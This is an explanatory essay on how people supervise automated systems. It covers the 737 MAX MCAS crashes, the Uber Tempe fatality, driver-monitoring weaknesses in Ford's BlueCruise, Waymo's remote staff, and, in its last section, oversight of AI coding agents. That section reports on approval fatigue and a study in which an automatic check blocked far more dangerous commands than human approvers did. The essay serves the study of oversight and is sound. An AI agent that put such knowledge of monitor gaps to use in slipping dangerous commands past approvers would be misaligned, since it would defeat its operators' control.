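The first crew countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor, then turned it back on. The problem returned almost immediately, which showed that it came through the motor, so he turned the motor off again. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitude readings and a runaway stabiliser, and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

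The next crew, on flight 610, faced the same fault. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, the two readings flagged in the messages. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes. This stopped MCAS, which does not act with the flaps out, but the crew had no way of knowing that because their manual did not mention the system. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly countered the last few.

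On the Ethiopian flight, the captain's angle-of-attack vane jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the other read about 15. Air France 447 reached only about 40 degrees when fully stalled, so a simple plausibility check could have rejected the reading. MCAS first pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to counter this about three seconds after it ended, but reversed only part of it. He fully countered the second push, but the aircraft was still nose-heavy from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

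The pilots now had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim about half a minute before impact, so the motor must have been reconnected. The crew may have wanted to use it to correct the trim. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots to use the cutout switches in this situation and leave them off. The Lion Air crews had lacked this advice, but the Ethiopian crew had it. The Ethiopian pilots used the switches only when the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and they did not leave them off.

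The NTSB took these details from preliminary reports. The final Indonesian investigation found several causes of the Lion Air crash, including design errors and a lack of information on how to handle the failure, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019).

### How the pilot entered the safety assessment

The US rule 14 CFR 25.1309 covers the safety of aircraft systems. To show that an airliner complies, a manufacturer usually lists the ways each system can fail and rates each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A more severe rating brings stricter requirements for the equipment, procedures and training.

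Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. A major failure might reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or add to their work, but should not destroy the aircraft. The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the column becoming heavier, and would correct the trim at once. If MCAS kept moving the stabiliser, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and carry out the procedure for it, which includes using the cutout switches. Boeing assumed that none of this would take exceptional skill or strength.

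Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would behave were the same for all its models and consistent with the FAA's guidance. They kept the rating at "major", which lowered the standard that the equipment had to meet.

Boeing had pilots test the hazard in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate a failed angle-of-attack vane, so the pilots in the simulator got far fewer warnings than the crews did in flight.

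| What the pilots noticed or could notice | Boeing's simulator tests | The three flights |
|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning | Yes | Yes |
| Heavier control column | Yes | Yes |
| Nose going down | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker | No | Yes |
| IAS DISAGREE | No | Yes |
| ALT DISAGREE | No | Yes |

Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to test how pilots responded to unintended MCAS operation, whatever the cause. One test can cover many faults if pilots see the same thing each time, but here what they saw depended on the cause. A pilot in the simulator had one problem to identify, while the Lion Air crews also had a shaking control column and two messages about their instruments.

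Another rule, 14 CFR 25.1322, required alerts to help the crew decide what to do, and to be easy to detect and understand "under all foreseeable operating conditions, including conditions where multiple alerts are provided". These flights had far fewer alerts than the alarm floods at Three Mile Island and Pembroke, but the alerts were still hard to act on. The disagreement messages led to checklists about airspeed and altitude, the stick shaker falsely warned of a stall, and none of these alerts pointed to the stabiliser.

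The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. The actions of the three crews support this conclusion. Each crew responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

### Questions inside Boeing

According to the House committee, FAA guidance assumed pilots would recognise and deal with a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. An international panel of regulators found no studies to support the agency's guidance on reaction times.

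In Boeing's own simulator tests in 2012, one of its pilots dealt with the runaway in about four seconds with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and judged the result "catastrophic". The engineer who described the tests asked whether Boeing should raise the rating, in case some pilots did not recognise the problem quickly enough. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated the ten-second result, but the committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about it.

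This result shows that even test pilots vary a lot, and the committee treats it as a major warning, but it does not explain the accidents very well. The simulated runaway happened during a tight turn, which probably left less time to recover than an ordinary climb. The crew of flight 610 kept control through most of the more than 20 pushes, so a single slow reaction did not cause the crash. They needed to work out that the pushes would continue until they disconnected the motor.

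Boeing had also considered repeated pushes and decided they were no worse than a single one, which is true only if pilots fully correct each push before the next. In a simulator, Indonesian investigators found that two uncorrected pushes were enough to make the column too heavy to move.

Some engineers came close to finding the problem. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack vane. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his trim inputs, another asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

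Participants in a meeting a week later discussed false readings and decided against a redesign. According to the minutes, a bad vane would also set off other systems, such as the stick shaker, and MCAS was "small in comparison". The participants took this to mean that MCAS would matter less, and did not consider that the other alerts might make it harder to recognise. Boeing later defended the decision, saying that its experts had expected crews to manage the situation with familiar techniques.

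Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one vane or could act repeatedly. He also had not known about the ten-second test.

### What the pilots could not see

In March 2016, hours after senior managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove it from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, described MCAS to the agency as "completely transparent to the flight crew". He meant that pilots would not notice it, which is almost the opposite of what researchers mean by transparency. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew that MCAS had been made more powerful.

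Boeing's chief executive later argued that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft and leave out unnecessary details of its systems. The principle is reasonable, but Boeing also had a commercial reason for saying little. It wanted to let airlines move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, staff worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more training and a harder certification. They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing trim system.

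MCAS works only with the flaps up, and pilots could have used that information. When the Lion Air crew extended the flaps, MCAS stopped pushing the nose down. If they had known about the flap condition, they might have understood why and left the flaps out.

Boeing also rejected a warning light for MCAS that appears in a design document from November 2012. The light would probably not have saved either flight, because it was meant to show that MCAS had failed to activate and would have stayed dark while MCAS was pushing the nose down. Pilots would have benefited mainly by learning that MCAS existed. Boeing said it had built the light's function into an existing light for trim system failures.

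According to an internal email from 2014, the safety rating of an MCAS failure would be "minor" if a light indicated it and "major" if not. The sender then asked what the crew would do if they saw such a light. Their response would depend on whether they knew what MCAS does.

The MAX was also supposed to have an alert called AOA DISAGREE, which appears when the readings from the two angle-of-attack vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. In 2015 Boeing's software supplier changed the alert to solve another display problem. After that, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack dial, which more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft lacked. Boeing tested and accepted the change without noticing this side effect.

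Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and postponed the repair until 2020. One employee wrote that pilots should have a bulletin about what they might be missing, but Boeing never sent one. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft on which it knew the alert did not work. Its manual for Lion Air, dated August 2018, still described the alert as working. A pilot who had read the manual would have taken the absence of an alert as evidence that the vanes agreed.

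A working AOA DISAGREE alert might not have saved flight 610. Boeing said that it had never meant the alert to prompt any particular action, and that the alert might direct crews to the airspeed and altitude alerts. The checklists for those alerts were the wrong ones for stopping MCAS. AOA DISAGREE would have identified the common cause of the stick shaker and the conflicting instruments, but a crew who had never heard of MCAS would have had little reason to connect an angle-of-attack vane with the stabilizer trim.

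The alert would probably have been more useful on the ground. After the first Lion Air flight, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude messages and a separate warning light to an engineer. A message about the vanes might have led engineers to the real fault before the aircraft flew again. A repair company had miscalibrated one vane, and Lion Air's maintenance staff had installed it without catching the error.

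### How often crews could afford to fail

After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". A senior FAA official, Ali Bahrami, later made the same argument to the committee. On this view, the crew was MCAS's backup if the vane failed. A union representative objected that the Lion Air pilots had not even known MCAS was on the aircraft.

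If the pilot is part of the system, it is fair to ask how reliable this part has to be. Suppose that a vane fails in a way that triggers MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours, and that regulators will accept one resulting crash in a billion hours. These rates are invented. A crash requires both a failed vane and a crew that does not recover, so

1/100,000 × share of crews that fail = 1/1,000,000,000

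Crews must fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 faults. If they fail in 1 in 100, there will be a crash every 10 million hours, which is 100 times the acceptable rate.

Boeing assumed that crews would respond correctly and did not estimate how often they would fail. A good estimate would have been difficult, since a 2002 study by the FAA and industry had found no method for calculating the probability of human error with a particular design. But the sum shows that the assumption was demanding, because very few people perform a rare, urgent and unfamiliar task correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000.

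Changing the equipment is much easier. Suppose MCAS acts only when both vanes give a high reading. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in

100,000 × 100,000 = 10 billion hours

This would meet the target even if no crew ever recovered. In practice, ice or a maintenance mistake can affect both vanes, and an aircraft may take off with one already faulty, as flight 610 did. Even so, comparing the two vanes' readings would have prevented the nose-down pushes on all three flights.

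These three flights, two of which crashed, cannot show how often crews fail, because investigators looked at them as a result of the crashes. If another crew had disconnected the motor and landed safely, investigators might never have heard of the flight. Even the first Lion Air flight is included only because the same aircraft crashed the next day. The cases also differ too much to be treated as repeats of one test, since the Ethiopian crew had the FAA's new advice and a much larger sensor error. Even if the three flights were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 9 to 99 per cent.

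The crashes are nevertheless strong evidence that crews fail more often than once in 10,000 faults. At that rate, two crashes would take about 20,000 faults on average. The world's airlines had 387 MAX aircraft in March 2019, so that would mean about fifty faults per aircraft in less than two years.

In December 2018 the FAA made its own estimate, assuming that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. It calculated that without a repair to MCAS there could be more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's expected 30-year life. It let the MAX keep flying because it expected a repair by July 2019 and thought its advice to pilots would be enough until then. The committee thinks 1 in 100 was far too optimistic, and the figure is hard to justify given that one of Boeing's test pilots had responded too late in a simulator.

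### Recommendations, law and the retrofit

In September 2019 the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that a failure could set off, and wanted other manufacturers to do the same wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to warn foreign regulators, develop proper methods for testing such assumptions, and build those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations concerned tools to help crews decide which of several alerts to deal with first.

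The need for such tools was already known. FAA researchers had warned in 1996 that secondary alerts could hide the main failure on some aircraft. French investigators had also found that the messages on Air France 447 did not help its crew diagnose the blocked probes.

Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash, and it began returning to service in late 2020. According to Boeing, the revised MCAS acts only if both angle-of-attack vanes agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. The crew's task is now much easier because they no longer have to identify the fault quickly to keep control.

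In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tightened the requirements for safety assessments and evaluating how pilots would respond. It also required new airliner designs to have a modern alerting system that helps crews set priorities. This requirement would have applied to two versions of the MAX still awaiting approval if they missed a deadline at the end of 2022. Congress waived the deadline in December 2022 but required airlines to retrofit the whole MAX fleet, as Air Freight News's *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* reports.

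The FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7, the smaller of the two, on 3 August 2026, after requiring changes to its flight-control software and alerting system. It approved the MAX 10 on 20 October, and Boeing expects to begin deliveries in 2027, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). AVweb describes the MAX 10 as the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law.

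The retrofit deadlines also run from the second approval. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains that the law gives one year for newly built aircraft and three for those already flying. From October 2027, every new MAX must have better protection against false angle-of-attack readings and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. From October 2029, airlines may not operate any MAX without these features.

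Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes the new system, whose software checks in five situations whether each angle-of-attack (AOA) vane behaves as it should. For example, a vane should swing briefly to a high angle as the aircraft lifts off, then return almost to zero as it gains speed. A vane hit by a bird may jump to a very high angle and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice. When a check fails, the software blocks the reading or replaces it with a safe value, and the pilots see "AOA FAIL" and which side has failed.

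This improves on AOA DISAGREE by telling the crew which vane to distrust and by stopping the bad reading from setting off the other alerts. Boeing searched several million flight records and found that the new checks would have caught every vane failure in them. The result is encouraging, but it covers only kinds of failure that have already happened. Boeing does not say how often the checks would wrongly reject a good vane.

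Canada's regulator first demanded the switch for silencing the stick shaker because it thought the noise and vibration made it harder for pilots to keep flying safely. Boeing intends the switch as a backup in case a false reading gets past the new checks. It would have removed one distraction from all three flights, but it also lets pilots mistakenly silence a real stall warning, such as the one on Air France 447.

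### One pilot at the controls

While American regulators were giving crews clearer alerts, some manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, and the resting pilot would need time to wake up fully before taking over. Nobody would be checking the lone pilot's actions either.

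Boeing's 2012 tests suggest that a second pilot can help. One test pilot stopped the runaway in four seconds with help, and another, who had less help, took more than ten. Two tests are too few to show how much difference the help made. Boeing's internal documents rated the failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic on the condition that crews were trained and worked as a team.

The MAX emergencies also began just after take-off, when both pilots would still be at the controls under the proposal. Air France 447 is a closer comparison, because the captain was resting when the speed probes froze. The two pilots in the cockpit did not recognise the stall, so having a second pilot does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. Under the proposal, a two-pilot crew would have had only one pilot in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected, 46 seconds before the stall warning began.

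## Drivers supervising partly automated cars, 2016–2026

The driver of a partly automated car may have no training and only a second or two to work out what has gone wrong, whereas an airline pilot has years of training and often a few minutes. One system in the car holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, while another steers to keep the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road and take over if the car does not respond to something. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere).

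The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the driver's main role as monitoring the automation, which people do poorly, as the laboratory studies of complacency had found. The NTSB also doubts that Level 2 makes driving safer. Collision warnings and automatic emergency braking reduce crashes, but when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared similar cars with and without Level 2, it found no further reduction from the steering and speed control. The cars were Nissans and BMWs built between 2013 and 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems.

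The NTSB investigated its first fatal Level 2 crash in 2016, when a Tesla driver died at Williston, Florida. Tesla's system used force on the steering wheel as its measure of whether the driver was attentive. The system was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with an experimental system that Uber eventually intended to run unsupervised. Until then, an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over when necessary. The operator that evening had three weeks of training and had completed the route 73 times in automatic mode, so she was much better prepared than an ordinary driver.

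The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before impact from the car's records and a camera facing the operator.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What the car or the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continued at 44 mph |
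| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then alternately an unknown object and a vehicle | No change |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | No change |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | The system held off braking for one second, without an alert |
| 1 | The same | The operator looked up |
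| 0.2 | The same | An alert sounded and the system planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The same | The operator turned the wheel |

The system used an object's type and previous positions to predict where it would go. Each time the software changed an object's classification, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new. It therefore kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

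Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the system waited while it checked that the hazard was real and gave the operator a chance to take over. After that, it braked hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether.

The delay was costly. When it began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres a second (43 mph) and had about 22 metres to go. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared over that whole distance, it would have hit Herzberg at

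√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres a second

This is about 18 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. The calculation assumes full braking from the first instant, but Uber also limited how abruptly the car could brake, which would have prevented this.

An alert at the start of the delay would probably have helped the operator little, because she looked up only a fifth of a second later and had no time to stop; she needed an earlier one. According to Volvo's simulation, its collision-warning system would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its automatic braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Uber had switched both off during automatic driving because its radars and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the braking system could not prioritise conflicting commands.

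The operator could have prevented the crash without any alert. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The operator had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She said she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity.

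Uber had made such inattention more likely. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the remaining operator also had to record unusual events on the tablet. Supervisors seldom watched recordings from the in-car cameras, although the company had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in under a year.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

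Only the operator faced criminal charges. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* identifies her as Rafaela Vasquez. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge gave her three years' probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish had already coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such outcomes. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that an operator can similarly absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

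Vasquez, the operator in the Tempe crash, could have braked at any moment but was watching a show instead of the road, so it is hard to say that she had no real control. But Uber alone decided to delay the system's braking by one second, disable the Volvo's own automatic braking and remove the second operator, and it relied on her attention to make these decisions safe. Convicting only her left Uber's decisions without a criminal penalty, even if the conviction was fair.

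### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested whether keeping drivers' eyes on the road is enough to ensure that they intervene when the automation fails to respond. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, each of whom supervised a highly reliable car for half an hour. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing either a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond.

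Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Given the sample size, the true rate under these conditions could plausibly be from about 19 to 39 per cent.

The drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but failed to realise that the car would not avoid it. Because the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, they expected it to deal with anything in front of it, despite the instructions.

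This mistake is hard to correct in time, because a car that will brake late looks the same at first as one that will not brake at all. Suppose a car normally starts to brake three seconds before it would reach an obstacle. A driver who expects this sees nothing wrong until then. If the driver takes one second to be sure that the car is not braking and another to press the pedal, only one second is left.

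A test track may exaggerate the effect, since drivers may assume that the experimenters would not let them hit anything dangerous. Some may also have thought a rubbish bag was not worth swerving for. These beliefs would explain some of the crashes, but the cause would still be what drivers expected to happen rather than distraction.

In related experiments, a hidden person simulated a more capable system that drivers did not have to supervise. The system signalled them to take over before the same kind of obstacle appeared, and none of them crashed. Drivers can evidently respond well if the car alerts them in time, but the car can do that only if it detects the problem, or at least detects that it has reached its limits.

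### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at night, and in both crashes neither the car nor its driver braked or steered away.

| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 75 mph | 72 mph |
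| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Deaths | The driver of the stationary car | The drivers of two stationary cars |
| What the Ford driver was doing | Looking mostly at the navigation screen | Probably using a phone |
| Alcohol | The driver of the stationary car was about four times over the legal standard | The Ford driver was about twice over it |

Ford's cruise control, by design, did not slow down above 65 mph for a vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. A separate emergency braking system remained on, but it braked only when the camera and radar together detected a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, with too little confidence to trigger the brakes. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

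The driver had little chance of learning this. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system and that the car might fail to detect vehicles without tail lights at night. But the manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off, and it said the emergency system could detect stationary vehicles at speeds up to the car's maximum. A driver who read the whole manual could reasonably expect the car to brake.

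Once the car passed 65 mph, it responded differently to the same obstacle, which was in effect a change of mode. The dashboard had separate icons for hands-free and hands-on driving, but the NTSB mentions no icon for this change.

Investigators nevertheless concluded that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash. In San Antonio, they had some evidence that the driver understood what BlueCruise could do. In Philadelphia, they could not interview the driver and had no information on how well she knew the system, so the conclusion is less certain for that crash. Both drivers were looking away from the road, so knowing about the cut-off would have helped only if it had made them look back at it.

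Ford defended the cut-off by pointing to false alarms. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking on a motorway endangers the vehicles behind. Because stopped vehicles are rare, most alarms could be false, as in a control room. That is a good reason not to brake on weak evidence, but a weaker one for allowing hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, where the driver is the only dependable protection against a stopped car.

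According to Newsday, Ford also says that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and that it monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention. Both are true of the cars in these crashes, but the monitoring did not get either driver to respond.

Each crash involved a drunk driver. In San Antonio, it was the driver of the stationary car, which may be why the car was there, and police found no sign that the Ford's driver had been drinking. In Philadelphia, the Ford's driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre (the legal limit is 0.08) and had also used cannabis. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and in March 2026 Newsday reported that the case had no trial date.

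Her condition makes the Philadelphia crash weaker evidence of how BlueCruise affects an ordinary driver's attention, since she might have missed the stationary cars even while steering by hand. But Ford had not designed the driver-facing camera to detect impairment. A separate feature monitored the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it could not work while the car was steering itself.

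Better automatic braking would make both failures less deadly. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least to start braking at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would slow to about 39 mph before impact if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. This would cut the estimated risk of a serious or fatal injury from 76 per cent to under 1 per cent.

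### How a car monitors its driver

Older systems sense whether the driver is applying force to the steering wheel, which reveals little about where the driver is looking. Newer ones use a camera, often on the steering column. Software estimates the direction of the driver's head and eyes, assigns it to a zone such as the windscreen or the navigation screen, and starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road. In the Ford, the first alert came after five seconds. If the driver still did not look back at the road, the alerts became more insistent and the car eventually slowed to a crawl or stopped.

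The San Antonio driver received two such alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds his eyes went back and forth:

| Where he looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Navigation screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Navigation screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Navigation screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five. The system classed him as attentive because a glance of just 0.2 seconds was enough to restart its timer. Such short glances are a poor way to spot anything unexpected. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people who briefly viewed road scenes missed 57 per cent of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1 scene in 100 contained one.

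In Philadelphia, the driver appeared to be holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators repeated this in a similar car, and the system recorded that the person reading the phone was looking through the windscreen. The camera was behind the wheel, facing the driver, and the phone was outside its view.

Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates cars for safety, asks for more from cars seeking its top ratings.

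| Behaviour | The Ford's monitoring | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Many short looks away | Not counted together | Detected when they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| What restarts the count of short looks | A 0.2-second look at the road restarts the only timer | A 2-second look at the road |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Recorded as looking at the road | Detected |

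The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no such requirement. In March 2026 the NTSB asked the country's road-safety regulator to introduce one that would cover repeated short glances and phones in the driver's line of sight. It also asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and do more to prevent speeding.

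These changes would fix obvious weaknesses, but the San Antonio crash suggests they would not be enough. When the last alert sounded, the Ford was about 270 metres from the stationary car, on a lit road with a clear line of sight of nearly 400 metres. The driver had time to stop if he had kept looking, but he glanced up just long enough to meet the system's requirement and went back to his screen. Euro NCAP's 3-second limit might have triggered that alert at least two seconds earlier, but he might have responded the same way.

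Monitoring also cannot detect whether a driver understands what the car will do. The drivers who crashed on the test track were looking at the road and would have passed any of these checks. There is fairly good evidence that alerts change where people look and put their hands, but much weaker evidence that they make people ready to act.

Changing the driver's task may therefore do more than adding alerts. The NTSB cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with a system that held its lane less precisely, although this works only if they keep their hands on the wheel. De Winter and colleagues tested a bigger change in a simulator with 91 people. In some conditions the person drove, and the computer took control only when an eye-tracker detected that the driver was distracted. This resembles Roscoe's old suggestion that machines should monitor people,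 but it gives up most of the convenience that leads people to buy these systems.

### Driverless taxis and remote staff

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to watch it. Waymo, which operates them in several American cities, employs remote staff who mostly answer requests from the cars. For example, a car that meets an unclear road closure can send pictures and a question. A person then replies with information or suggests a route, but the software still drives the car.

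Having the car request help from remote staff removes the hardest part of the supervisor's job, because nobody has to watch for hours for a rare failure. But this works only if the car detects that it needs help. If it misreads a scene with high confidence, it sends no request, and the remote staff provide no protection.

Even a car that recognises a difficulty and asks for help may not get it in time. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many first asked a person to confirm. Much as in an alarm flood, the requests came in faster than staff could deal with them, and cars stood still at junctions, some blocking traffic.

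In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus. Its software correctly identified the need to check whether the bus had its warning signals on, and sent the question to a remote worker. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

Remote help also takes time, so it is suitable only where the car can safely wait. In Tempe, the software's changing classifications could have been treated as a sign of difficulty more than two seconds before impact. No remote worker could have assessed the scene and replied before the car reached Herzberg, so the car would have had to slow down before asking for help.

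## People supervising AI agents, 2023–2026

Waymo's remote staff mostly wait for a car to send them a question. Since 2023, a growing number of people have supervised AI agents in a similar way. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, connected to tools that let it do things such as run commands on a computer, edit files or fill in web forms.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault that charges some customers twice. The model writes a command, such as one that opens the billing code, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result. The model then writes the next command. After dozens or hundreds of these steps, it writes a short report and stops. The programmer is the operator and is responsible for everything the agent has changed, but may have spent most of that time on other work.

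### Where the user can step in

The user can approve single actions, approve a plan before the work starts, or check the finished work. Many agents allow all three.

| What the user checks | What the user sees | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | A command, with a request to allow it | One harmful command among many harmless ones |
| A plan | A list of intended steps | A step that the agent later carries out differently |
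| The finished work | Changed files, test results and the agent's report | A fault that no test covers |

Approving each action gives the user a chance to stop any harmful command before it runs, but it interrupts them constantly. Approving a plan takes one decision and can catch a misunderstanding early. Checking at the end is too late to prevent irreversible harm, such as deleted data.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervised AI agents at work. Some set limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing things it must never delete. Many drafted a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces. The developers rarely watched the agent work, probably because small jobs finished quickly. They talked most about reviewing the result, which was hard because they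 had not written the code. Each correction meant another full review, since the agent might have changed something else.

The developers coped by taking shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the agent's explanations, and trusted it most in areas they knew least about. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, because a developer who checked everything would lose most of the time the agent saves. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. All 17 used agents regularly, so less experienced users may well check less.

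### Approval fatigue

An agent that stops for approval before every command produces a stream of prompts, nearly all for harmless commands. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading such prompts closely and accept them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most commands deserve approval, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore tested what people do when a command is dangerous.

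Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though the command never actually ran. Anthropic also gave the commands to its "auto mode", in which a second program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's system.

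People blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and the automatic check blocked 937 (89 per cent). The check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the check had allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either one could stop a command, the two together would have stopped

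937 + 6 = 943

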